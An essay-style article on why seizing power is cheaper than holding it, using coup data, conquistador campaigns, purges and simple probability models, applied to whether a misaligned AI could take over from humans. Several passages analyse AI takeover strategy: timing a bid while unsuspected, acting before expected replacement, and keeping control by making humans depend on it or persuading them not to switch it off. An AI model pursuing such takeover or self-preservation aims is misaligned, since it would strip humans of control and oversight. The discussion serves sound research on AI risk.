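# The cost of holding power compared with the cost of seizing it, for human usurpers and for a misaligned AI

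## The argument that power is cheap to seize and expensive to hold

Taking power and keeping it are separate problems. A small group of officers can sometimes capture a government in a day, with few soldiers and few deaths. They may then spend years fending off rivals, buying loyalty and putting down revolts, and still lose office. Historians and political scientists have long studied both problems in coups, conquests and occupations. The distinction now also matters to a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that an AI system could one day take power from humans. Certain past conquests took few resources, which suggests to them that an AI could succeed from a weak starting position. The counterargument is that holding power takes more effort and resources than seizing it.

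A seizure is the single event of taking control of a government or another decisive position. The holding cost is the money, force, concessions and risk it continually takes for a ruler to stay in control afterward. The removal rate is the yearly risk that whoever holds power loses it. A coup, the most familiar kind of seizure, is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive.

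A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers train AI systems rather than write out their goals, and nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that training instils the intended ones. Money, equipment and influence help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals may have reason to gather them and to stop humans from switching it off. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales defines AI takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. Bales analyses this possibility, though he guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

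### What counts as holding power

A ruler holds power for as long as people mostly carry out the ruler's orders and nobody installs a replacement. A ruler can do so while governing badly, and without legitimacy, meaning without either a right to rule or a general belief among the ruled that such a right exists.

Governing badly can still raise a ruler's removal rate. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and power at the Forethought Institute, gave an example from Ghana in an interview with Daniel Filan (2025), *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers there took power in a coup, but discontent with their rule spread so widely that they handed the country back to a more democratic government.

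Preventing others from reversing a change is easier than ruling them. Someone who publishes a state secret, for example, makes a change that nobody can undo, but doesn't rule anyone as a result. Similarly, Bales points out that an AI that only wanted to stop humans from threatening it might only need to keep a few dangerous technologies out of their hands, much as governments already do with private citizens. He distinguishes power over others, which is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not, from power to achieve things in the world. An agent can have a great deal of the second kind without commanding anyone. The argument that power is hard to hold is mainly about commanding people, so it has less force against an AI that wants only to be left alone.

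### Why a small outlay might be enough

The disputed claim is that someone with few resources can gain decisive influence over a whole society. Coups are the obvious evidence for it. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak's definition of a coup, in which plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to displace the government from the rest. By this definition, the plotters need to win over only that segment.

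Davidson, following Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, argues that the rest of the army gives way because soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath within their own ranks. Each wants to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Before the coup, they may all dislike the government and still obey it because each expects the others to enforce its orders. The plotters have to make each soldier expect the others to side with the coup instead. They capture the radio station and announce, without wild exaggeration, that the senior generals are with them. They occupy a few important buildings so that the announcement looks true. Sometimes they call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has already agreed, and nobody dares to object.

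Many coups involve no bloodshed. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army can prevail even if two thirds of it prefers the old government, as long as those two thirds do not know how many they are.

Conquest is a second source of evidence, and *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) explicitly applies it to AI, using three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso usually had about a thousand European troops, and by 1513 he had carried out a plan to capture the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean. All three found local allies and had better technology than their opponents, though not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo, who says that he is no historian,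 concludes that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. He argues that the AI would need only an edge in cunning and technology roughly as large as the conquistadors', not miraculous weapons.

### The four premises of the counterargument

The counterargument grants that seizures can be cheap and denies that they deliver what the claim promises. It has four premises:

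1. A seizure yields only nominal control.
2. Real control needs the continuing cooperation or coercion of many people.
3. Securing that cooperation or coercion is costly, and the effort often fails.
4. A misaligned AI would be in the same position as a human usurper.

If all four hold, a cheap seizure does not give lasting control, to a general or to an AI.

Kokotajlo's own chronology shows that early control can be nominal. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage and for a time ruled the capital, Tenochtitlán, through him. By July 1520 the inhabitants were in revolt. They besieged the Spaniards in the palace, and the Spaniards murdered the emperor and fought their way out overnight with heavy losses. Cortés began the final assault on the city in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, at least 160 times the force he had landed with.

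Peru took longer to conquer. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in an ambush, and the Spaniards later ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, who escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The conquerors then fought one another while putting down further revolts, and they did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo is right that small forces started both conquests, but the size of those forces is a poor measure of the time and effort either conquest took.

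The premise about cooperation is much older than the debate about AI. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was surprised at how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this to free governments and also to the most despotic and military ones, where the ruler still cannot personally overpower the palace guard.

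Davidson's account of coups is close to Hume's, and it gives reasons to expect power to be both hard and easy to hold. If plotters win by changing what soldiers expect of one another, a rival can change it again. But once the new expectation has settled, anyone who speaks against the new rulers is in danger, and the general silence protects those rulers as it protected their predecessors. Davidson treats changing expectations as the hard part and what follows as filling in the details. That fits poorly with his Ghanaian case. Perhaps his view applies to a regime's first weeks, when fear of standing alone can keep it in power, and the Ghanaian case to a longer period, because that fear may protect a regime much less after years of visible failure.

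The classic text for the premise about cost is Machiavelli's *The Prince*, the early sixteenth-century handbook on winning and keeping states. Machiavelli wrote that private citizens who become princes by luck or by other people's arms have "little trouble in rising, but much in keeping atop". His main example is Cesare Borgia, who gained his territories through his father, Pope Alexander VI, and French troops. To keep them, Borgia hired away the followers of the rival Orsini and Colonna families with pay and offices. He lured the Orsini leaders into a trap and had them killed. He sent a brutal governor to pacify the Romagna, then executed him in public to deflect the hatred the governor had caused. He also killed as many of the dispossessed lords as he could reach. Then his father died, Borgia fell gravely ill, and he lost his state. Machiavelli mostly blames bad luck, and he describes only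 one career, that of a man he admired. Still, the case contains every element of the holding cost: money, force, concessions and a large remaining risk.

Machiavelli thought that power is sometimes harder to seize than to hold. Francesco Sforza became Duke of Milan "with a thousand anxieties" and then kept the duchy with little trouble. Hiero of Syracuse did much the same, which Machiavelli attributes to his having built up his own soldiers and alliances. Elsewhere in *The Prince*, Machiavelli gives a general explanation by comparing two monarchies of his time. The Ottoman sultan governed through servants whom he appointed and moved at will, so an invader would find no disaffected lord to let him in, but after victory would face nobody with a following of his own. The king of France ruled among barons whose subjects were loyal to them, so an invader could always find a discontented baron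 to let him in, but afterwards could neither satisfy all the barons nor exterminate them.

If this is right, seizing power is often easy for the same reason that holding it is hard: many people in the society have power of their own. This helps the counterargument where it is most needed, since control will tend to be hard to keep in societies that are easy to take over. The counterargument is weaker where one centre commands everything and no one else has a following, because whoever captures the centre may keep it easily.

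A more direct objection is that conquest is usually profitable. It came up in the discussion of a talk by Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, after one commenter supposed that a newly conquered region is a net cost, or close to it, for about a generation, because it ties down troops and supplies few. Others replied that 98% of Cortés's army consisted of native allies, that he sent native armies against neighbouring peoples straight after his victory, and that money flowed overwhelmingly from America to Spain. One reply was that empires could hardly have grown if ruling territory normally lost money. The commenter asked why, in that case, no empire has covered the world. Another participant noted that the Mongols, with about 110 million subjects, split in a war of succession within a generation.

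These remarks come from interested amateurs, but they expose an ambiguity in the word "expensive". Holding power can require constant payments and still be profitable if the income exceeds them. The counterargument depends only on the need for constant payments, whether or not holding power is profitable. For Cortés, a large part of the expense was rewarding his native soldiers. The people of Tlaxcala, his chief allies, received favoured status under Spanish rule, and the Spaniards left local power structures mostly intact in the first years because they had to work through them.

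The last premise, that an AI would be in a usurper's position, has some support from people who worry about both AI-enabled human coups and takeover by AI itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, write that the two have "pretty similar threat models". Kokotajlo imagines an AI that rules through people, with the humans who obey it putting down the rebellions of those who do not. Such an AI would need loyal followers just as a general does. Bales adds reasons for an AI not to use force. Humans would probably retaliate, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and they might form alliances with other AI systems that had their own reasons to resist. The AI might do better to trade with humans than to subdue them.

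But even if an AI seized power much as a human usurper does, it might not face the same difficulties afterwards. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, in which an AI is strong enough to gain power over humans but still weak enough to want their labour or fear their resistance. The comparison with a usurper fits an AI in that zone. A more capable AI would have little to gain from people's labour and little to fear from their resistance, and Bales says it is open to dispute whether any system would ever spend time in the zone. Davidson makes a related point about Ghana, where the soldiers needed the rest of society to cooperate, whereas sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refused. Of the four premises, the one that an AI would resemble a usurper after taking power has the least historical support.

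### A simple model

A short formula shows how the chance of taking power and the chance of keeping it combine. Let p be the probability that a seizure succeeds, and let r be the removal rate, which for simplicity stays constant. In any short stretch of time the ruler then loses power with a probability of r times the length of that stretch. Compounding these small risks over t years leaves a probability of e^(−rt) that the ruler has survived all of them, where e is the constant 2.718. So the chance that someone who attempts a seizure is still ruling after t years is

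p × e^(−rt).

If p = 0.5, r = 0.15 and t = 5, the exponent is −0.75, e^(−0.75) is about 0.47, and half of that is about 24%. A plotter with an even chance of taking the palace therefore has roughly a one in four chance of holding it five years later. The value of r is made up for illustration, not estimated from the record of actual coup leaders.

Over long periods, a low removal rate (r) improves the chance of still ruling more than a certain seizure does. Raising the probability of a successful seizure (p) from 0.5 to 1 doubles the chance of still ruling at any later date. The chance after five years rises to 47%, but the chance after twenty years is still only 5%. If p stays at 0.5 and r falls to 0.03, the chance after twenty years is 27%.

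A constant r also implies that every ruler eventually falls, which is too strong. Machiavelli observed that Rome's hold on Spain, France and Greece became secure only once the memory of their old principalities had faded. If r starts at 0.15 and halves every five years, the risks add up to a finite total, and the plotter with an even chance of success has about a 17% chance of seizing power and never losing it.

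However, removal rates do not normally fall without effort. A ruler lowers r by paying a higher holding cost: wages for loyal troops, garrisons, offices for former enemies, and a share of the proceeds for allies. Much of what Borgia did in the Romagna was an attempt to lower r in this way. In these terms, the counterargument is that a small outlay may be enough for a high p, but r stays high until the ruler starts paying the holding cost.

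A misaligned AI is therefore an exception to this argument only if it can keep r low without spending resources to do so. It might manage this if humans depended on it too heavily to switch it off, if it had persuaded them to leave it in place, or if machines did the work of everyone whose refusal could hurt it. An AI with enough resources to cover the full holding cost every year could also stay in power, but it would not be an example of decisive influence from a small outlay.

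## Why about half of coup attempts fail

Coups are the easiest way to test the counterargument's first premise, that seizing power gives only nominal control, because scholars have recorded the outcomes of hundreds of attempts since 1945. About half failed, some after the plotters had already detained the leader.

The standard list of coup attempts and the definition of a coup given earlier both come from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by the political scientists Powell and Thyne. Under that definition, an attempt must be illegal, which excludes the case of the Thai general who in 2008 advised his prime minister to step down. It must also be overt, which excludes plots and rumours; governments sometimes invent these to justify repression. Finally, the plotters must belong to the state they attack, so the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 does not count.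 Powell and Thyne treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

### The counts

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The rate was close to half in most of the world: 51.5% in Africa, 48.3% in the Americas, 45.8% in the Middle East and 55.9% in Asia. Europe's rate was 33.3%, but it had only 12 attempts. They still update their list. In late August 2026 they tentatively added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow within weeks, so any current total is provisional.

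The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is broader and covers 1945 to early 2026. It lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which are plots that never got as far as an attempt. The success rate is 54% if the conspiracies are left out and 41% if they count as failures.

The Cline Center also includes self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally extends or keeps power. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of these from their list of candidate events. The Cline Center's researchers reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them to their own data. Chin, Carter and Wright's Colpus dataset, published in 2021, separates coups that aim to replace a whole regime from those that aim to replace only its leader. About half of the attempts it records since 1946 also failed.

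Coup attempts have become much rarer, while their success rate has changed less. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year since 2010. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) reports that the success rate stayed comparatively stable over the long decline. Powell and Thyne's figures still show some fluctuation, with peaks around 1970 and 1980, a fall until the turn of the century, and 12 successes in 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010.

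Journalists have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* appeared in 2016, and a few years later GZERO Media reported that coups had become less common and less successful. There are so few attempts a year that chance alone could explain either conclusion. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, 12 or more out of 18 would still succeed about 12% of the time.

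### What the seven-day rule leaves out

Powell and Thyne call the one-week threshold somewhat arbitrary. They considered counting a coup as successful only if it installed a government of the plotters' choosing, but rejected this because outsiders can rarely tell what plotters want. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005, for example, held elections and banned members of the military from standing. Their coup would fail the stricter test even though they may have done what they intended.

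Holding power for a week shows little about control. A junta that falls on the eighth day counts as a success in the data, just like one that rules for thirty years. Whether provincial governors, courts or tax offices obeyed the new rulers doesn't affect the classification. Separate evidence covers how long coup leaders last after the first week.

The success rate in these datasets estimates p, the chance that the seizure succeeds, in the formula p × e^(−rt). It gives almost no information about r, the removal rate. The danger to new rulers is concentrated at the start. Governments put down many attempts quickly, while most of the army is still deciding whom to obey. If the danger were spread evenly over time, the seven-day rule would hardly matter, because at a removal rate of 0.15 a year a ruler has only about a 0.3% chance of falling in any given week.

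The first premise is most plausible for those early days. By the end of a week, most commanders have probably stopped waiting, and the new rulers may actually control the capital. The premise therefore doesn't hold for every seizure, because in some coups nominal control turns into obedience quickly and with little effort.

### Officers who want to be on the winning side

To explain why some plotters survive those days, Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power*, the source of Davidson's account of coups, that a coup is a coordination game. In such a game, each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on beliefs about them. Singh rejects two other explanations. One treats a coup as a battle, a view that a review in War on the Rocks associates mainly with Luttwak, who emphasised secrecy, speed and tactical skill. The other treats a coup as a violent election, which the more popular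 side wins. Singh studied attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. He also used hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, according to a review on the political-science site Good Authority.

As in Davidson's account, an officer's opinion of the government matters less than his guess about what the other commanders will do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how hard it is for people on the ground to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and how dangerous it is to choose the wrong side. An officer may be shot for resisting a coup that succeeds or for joining one that fails.

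Plotters try to settle all these guesses at once, which Singh calls "making a fact". If a few commanders believe that nearly everyone has joined and declare their support, their belief becomes closer to the truth, and other commanders have more reason to share it. A government can defeat a coup in the same way, by showing early that loyal commanders are still in charge.

Baker and colleagues model this idea mathematically, with θ as the strength of the regime, measured as the share of potential participants who must join for the coup to succeed. Everyone who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails. A regime with θ below 0 falls no matter what anyone does, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody joins. When θ is between 0 and 1, the outcome depends on what people expect one another to do.

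Now suppose that each person has a private estimate of θ that is very slightly wrong. Someone on the borderline between joining and staying out then has no idea how many others will join, and treats every share from none to all as equally likely. From that person's point of view the coup succeeds with probability 1 − θ, so joining is worth the risk when (1 − θ)b is at least θk. The coup therefore succeeds if

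θ ≤ b/(b + k).

In the model, if participants would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, the coup brings down any regime that half the potential participants could overthrow. If the loss would be three times the gain, the threshold drops to a quarter. A regime that would fall to a third of the participants then survives, because too few of them dare to go first. Harsher punishment can thus protect a government without adding soldiers to its side. However, Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that give only limited support to predictions of this kind.

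Rank matters in Singh's theory because it makes the plotters' claim believable. Listeners are more likely to believe that the army has taken over if the chief of staff announces it than if a sergeant does, because they may doubt that the generals are behind the sergeant. Singh found that attempts by higher-ranking plotters succeeded more often, and Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found that coups from the top of the military were much more likely to succeed than those from the middle and lower ranks. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, coded 474 coups by the leaders' rank and found that senior officers were the largest group.

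Sutton (2016), in a review of Singh's *Seizing Power* with the same title, points out that senior officers may have an advantage in coups because they command more firepower. If credibility explains their advantage instead, a coup needs very little force. Sutton finds the Ghanaian cases convincing but the statistics less so, because they rest on only two correlates of success: rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. He also notes that Singh's theory assumes officers care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and political beliefs.

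Even if Singh is right, a general's coup takes more resources than it seems to. The general already has a rank, a chain of command that habitually obeys him and personal knowledge of the other commanders. The state spent decades creating those assets, so the plotters don't have to. Someone without them could not expect the same odds with the same few hundred soldiers. The evidence that power can be seized with few resources is therefore mostly about insiders.

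### Why the rate stays near one half

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that the success rate of coups, about one half, reflects the odds that plotters demand before they act, rather than how well governments defend themselves. Plotters choose when to move and may be executed if they fail, so they wait for the first moment at which their prospects justify the risk.

Suppose plotters gain B if a coup succeeds, lose C if it fails, and neither gain nor lose anything by waiting. An attempt with success probability p is worthwhile when pB is at least (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is at least C/(B + C). If B and C are equal, the plotters act once their chance of success reaches one half.

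Imagine two countries with plotters of this kind. In one, quarrels within the elite raise a coup's chance of success to one half every two years. The other is better defended, and its plotters get such an opening only once every twenty years. It faces a tenth as many coup attempts, but about half the attempts succeed in both countries. This would explain why the success rate has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer.

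Zhu (2024) similarly argues in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* that whether anyone attempts a coup depends critically on its expected outcome. In Baker and colleagues' model, by contrast, an attempt occurs whenever the average benefit of overthrowing the regime is positive, and the regime's strength affects only whether the attempt succeeds. If Capozza is right, someone using this model would wrongly attribute a fall in attempts to a fall in the benefits of a coup when fear had deterred the plotters.

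Capozza also argues that the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rate, which counts against Sutton's suggestion that senior officers win by outgunning their opponents. Still, arms are one of three sources of influence in Capozza's model, along with command and proximity, so plotters presumably need some force in the right place. In the model, having more people does not help them.

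The selection argument yields a rate near one half only if the gains and losses from a coup are roughly equal in most countries and decades, and it is not obvious why they should be. Plotters can also misjudge their chances, and some are in danger if they wait. Suppose B and C are equal, but an officer expects a purge that would be half as bad for him as a failed coup. He should then act once his chance of success reaches 25%.

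The 50% figure may therefore be a poor guide to how a new kind of plotter would fare, because it describes only attempts that human insiders thought worth risking their lives on. A misaligned AI might accept long odds if it expected its developers to replace it anyway, or if it had little to lose by failing. It might instead wait for much better odds than a colonel would, if its position was improving and nobody suspected it. Against identical defences, an AI would usually fail if it accepted long odds and usually succeed if it waited for good ones. The frequency of attempts may be a better measure of how strong those defences are, but only for plotters who weigh risks as past plotters did.

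### Moscow, August 1991

By Singh's theory, the men who tried to oust the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev should have had excellent prospects. They included his vice-president, prime minister, defence minister, interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They wanted to stop him from signing a treaty that would have shifted power from the central government to the Soviet republics.

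On the afternoon of Sunday 18 August, the plotters cut the telephone lines at Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea, and a delegation demanded that he declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused, and they went ahead without him. At about 6 a.m. on Monday, state radio and television announced that Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee had taken charge. Tanks drove into Moscow during the morning.

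The committee had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. He reached the Russian parliament building that morning, and around 1 p.m. he climbed onto a tank outside it and denounced the coup. In the late afternoon the committee held a televised press conference at which the vice-president's hands visibly shook. State television's main evening news then showed Yeltsin on the tank. By night, a few tank crews had gone over to his side. Anyone watching could now see that the outcome was uncertain, an impression that plotters in a coordination game must prevent.

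On Tuesday tens of thousands of people gathered around the parliament. The committee's commanders planned to storm it early on Wednesday with KGB special forces, paratroopers and interior ministry troops. Shortly after midnight, three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The assault did not take place. Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that was to lead it, were unwilling to attack, and army commanders held their men back. Participants later disagreed about who refused first and whether anyone ever gave a final order. But the committee clearly lost the obedience of its forces between midnight and about 3 a.m. on 21 August, less than two days after the first broadcast. In the morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow.

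Powell and Thyne code the August 1991 Soviet coup attempt as a failure because it displaced Gorbachev for only three days. It is also a very good example of the first premise, because the committee controlled the ministries and state television and formally commanded the army, but could not get its special forces to attack the Russian parliament building.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol began in an even stronger position, as the lawful commander-in-chief. He attempted a self-coup, which falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition. Shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December, he declared martial law on television. A military decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members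 demand it. Yoon therefore had to prevent any 151 of the 300 members from meeting and voting to lift it.

Police blocked the gates, but many members got in, some by climbing the fence. Crowds gathered outside, and people broadcast the scene live from their phones. Special forces began landing by helicopter shortly before midnight. At about 12:30 a.m. soldiers broke windows to enter the main building, where staff had piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers soon began to withdraw, and at around 4:30 a.m. Yoon announced that he would lift martial law.

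The crucial orders had failed before the vote. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special warfare command, later testified that Yoon had telephoned him and ordered him to have the members dragged out, and that he had not carried out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital defence command testified that he had received a similar order from his superior and had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove the members. When the Constitutional Court dismissed him in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

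On this evidence, obedience broke down at around 12:30 a.m., about two hours after the broadcast. By then the soldiers had obeyed orders to board the helicopters, land at the Assembly and smash its windows, but they held back when the next step was to use force against the members. Likewise, in Moscow, crews drove their tanks into the city as ordered, but special forces would not storm the parliament. Although an army is only one of a ruler's pillars of support, the institutions whose cooperation a ruler needs, its hesitation was enough to defeat the attempt in both cities. Yoon and the Moscow committee each had far more firepower available than their opponents, and extra troops would have helped only if they had been more willing to carry out the order that the others had balked at.

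## Counter-coups, purges and the price of loyalty

Plotters who succeed where the Moscow committee failed still depend on the soldiers who obeyed them. Burkina Faso had two successful coups in 2022, eight months apart. The second was a counter-coup, meaning a coup against people who had taken power by one. Its leader had supported the first coup.

### Burkina Faso since 2022

In November 2021, jihadist insurgents killed about 50 gendarmes at Inata, a northern post that had been short of food for weeks. President Roch Kaboré replaced several commanders in response, and in December he put Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba in charge of security in the capital. Damiba overthrew him on 24 January 2022 and promised to turn the war around.

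The insurgents kept gaining ground. In late September they ambushed a supply convoy in the north and killed more than two dozen soldiers. On 30 September Captain Ibrahim Traoré, an artillery officer, announced on television that he had removed Damiba for failing against the insurgents. Damiba had made much the same charge against Kaboré. For two days it was unclear which of the two officers most of the army would follow. Damiba then resigned in return for promises that included a guarantee of his safety, and left for Togo.

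Both coups easily pass the seven-day test for success. But Damiba's fellow officers wanted better results in the war, and he could not deliver them. He also could not protect himself by weakening the army, because he needed it to fight the insurgents.

Traoré has had to guard against being overthrown himself. His government recruited tens of thousands of civilian volunteers to fight alongside the army and formed new rapid-intervention battalions. It reported foiled plots in September 2023, September 2024 and April 2025, and arrested a number of officers. Outsiders cannot confirm all of these plots. Traoré completed his third year in power in September 2025, so the second coup within months was not quickly followed by a third.

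### How long coup leaders last

Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, compared 141 leaders who entered by coup with 72 who extended their own rule by a self-coup. On average, the coup leaders lasted 5.4 years, while the self-coup leaders lasted 10.8 years after their legal terms ran out. After controlling for factors including income, political violence and the leader's age, Zhu found that coup leaders' risk of losing power by force at any given moment was 2.42 times that of self-coup leaders.

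Zhu's figures also give a rough estimate of the removal rate, r. Opponents forced out 70 of the 141 coup leaders, who ruled for an average of 5.4 years, or about 760 years in total, so r was roughly 0.09 a year. The same calculation gives 0.036 for the self-coup leaders, with 28 removals in about 780 years. If r stays at 0.09, a plotter with an even chance of seizing power has about a 32% chance of still ruling five years later and an 8% chance after twenty years. These odds are better than those implied by the illustrative rate of 0.15, but still poor.

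The two groups are selected differently, which probably explains some of the gap between them. Zhu counts a self-coup only if the leader stays in power for at least six months, which leaves out the quickest failures. A leader who has served a full legal term has also shown that he can keep the army's support. And a short reign is not always a defeat. According to *Electoral Reversals*, which covers coups from 1960 to 2001, most successful coups after 1990 led to competitive elections within five years.

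The people who remove dictators usually come from inside the regime. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* covers 303 dictators who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16. These figures exclude the many dictators who died in office or left by regular procedures. Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a "coup", including the one in which Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

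Coups also tend to recur in the same countries. In Zhu's tally, 11 countries account for 154 of the world's 491 attempts between 1950 and 2023. African Arguments' *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix*, an opinion piece based on data from 1960 to 2024, reports that about seven in ten African countries that had one successful coup later had a second. But these figures describe countries over decades. A second coup may come long after the first coup's leader has gone, and poverty could make a country prone to both.

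In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), Londregan and Poole tried to separate the effect of poverty from that of earlier coups, using data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They found that a coup makes further coups more likely, even after accounting for income. The effect lasts for up to six years, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Goldring and Matthews (2023) in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*.

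Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, studied 438 authoritarian leaders from 1969 to 2003 and found that, for about their first three years, those who took power by coup were less likely than other dictators to lose it to a coup. Their risk started low and then rose quickly. Sudduth's explanation resembles Singh's account of coups as coordination games. After a successful coup, officers can see that enough of their colleagues support the new ruler to make a challenge look hopeless. As time passes, they can infer less from the coup about whom their colleagues support now.

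Sudduth's findings and those of Londregan and Poole could both be right. A country that has just had a coup may be more prone to coups than one with a settled government, while its new ruler is still safer than a new dictator who took office some other way. Zhu's data show coup leaders falling quickly at first, but Zhu compares them with self-coup leaders and counts every kind of forced exit. The counterargument does not depend on the danger being greatest at the start, but a three-year grace period gives the ruler time to reduce that danger.

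### Why allies are dangerous

No dictator personally controls enough force to govern alone, so each one shares power with generals, party leaders or other allies. Svolik argues that these bargains are fragile because no independent authority can enforce them. If a dictator promises a colonel a ministry and breaks the promise, the colonel's only real sanction is to help overthrow him. The dictator knows this, so he has a reason to weaken the colonel first.

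Partners in a coup are especially worrying allies because, as Goldring and Matthews point out, they have already shown that they are willing to overthrow a ruler. They have also learned how to do it. Yet the new ruler still needs strong commanders, because an army too weak to remove him may also be too weak to protect him from insurgents, crowds or foreign enemies. A misaligned AI might escape this dilemma by needing no allies, unless copies of it could turn on one another.

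### Purges and when to carry them out

A ruler can remove dangerous officers by purging them, but doing so also warns them. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Officers loyal to Musharraf refused to follow his replacement, and within 17 hours they had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

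Sudduth uses a two-period model to work out when officers will put up with a purge. Let q₁ be the chance that a coup against the ruler would succeed now, and let q₂ be the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left the officers alone. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to q₂/(1 + c). It has no effect on the present chance, because dismissed officers keep their influence for a while and their replacements need time to take control. The officers can see the purge happening, so they wait only if waiting will leave them at least as strong as they are today:

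q₁ ≤ q₂/(1 + c), or equivalently c ≤ q₂/q₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup would have a 20% chance of success now, just after the new ruler has seized power, and a 60% chance in a few years. The ruler can then purge up to c = 2, which keeps the later chance at 20%. The officers tolerate this because waiting leaves them no worse off than striking today. In effect, the purge makes their temporary weakness permanent. But if a coup already has a 60% chance, even a small purge gives the officers a reason to strike immediately.

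The purge also reduces the payment needed to keep the officers loyal. In the model's second period, the ruler has to offer them as much as they could expect to gain from a coup, so cutting their chance of success from 60% to 20% cuts the payment by two thirds.

Actual purges fit the model fairly well. Sudduth found that coup leaders purged their militaries most at the start of their rule, and that for about six years they purged more than other dictators did. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry dismissed three of the officers who had helped him take power in 1969. One of them launched a coup, but other officers refused to join it and it failed. The study mainly explains when rulers purge, though, and even a well-timed purge may extend a ruler's time in power less than he hopes.

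A purge can also remove people the ruler needs. Goldring and Matthews examined 289 members of 32 ruling bodies formed after coups between 1948 and 2000. Rulers were more likely to purge civilians than members of the military and security services, whom they needed for protection. But among the military and security members, those who had played a key role in the coup were significantly more likely to be purged than the rest.

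The leading example is Iraq, where Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in 1968 with two other senior officers, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash. Saddam Hussein, another member of the ruling council, persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning a coup. Al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti, who was later assassinated in Kuwait, and then sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador. This removed al-Bakr's most obvious rivals, but Saddam kept gaining power and pushed al-Bakr aside in 1979.

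### Rival security forces

Instead of removing officers, a ruler can keep armed forces outside the army's command, such as presidential guards and militarised police, that may fight back if the army rebels. Measures that make a coup harder, including these forces, purges and payments for loyalty, are called coup-proofing.

De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that rival forces make a coup attempt less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for units to coordinate. But they do not reduce the number of attempts. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, an interview about her later book, De Bruin says they can even provoke new attempts because regular soldiers resent the competition. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she adds that having several armed forces in one country makes a coup attempt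 more likely to grow into a civil war.

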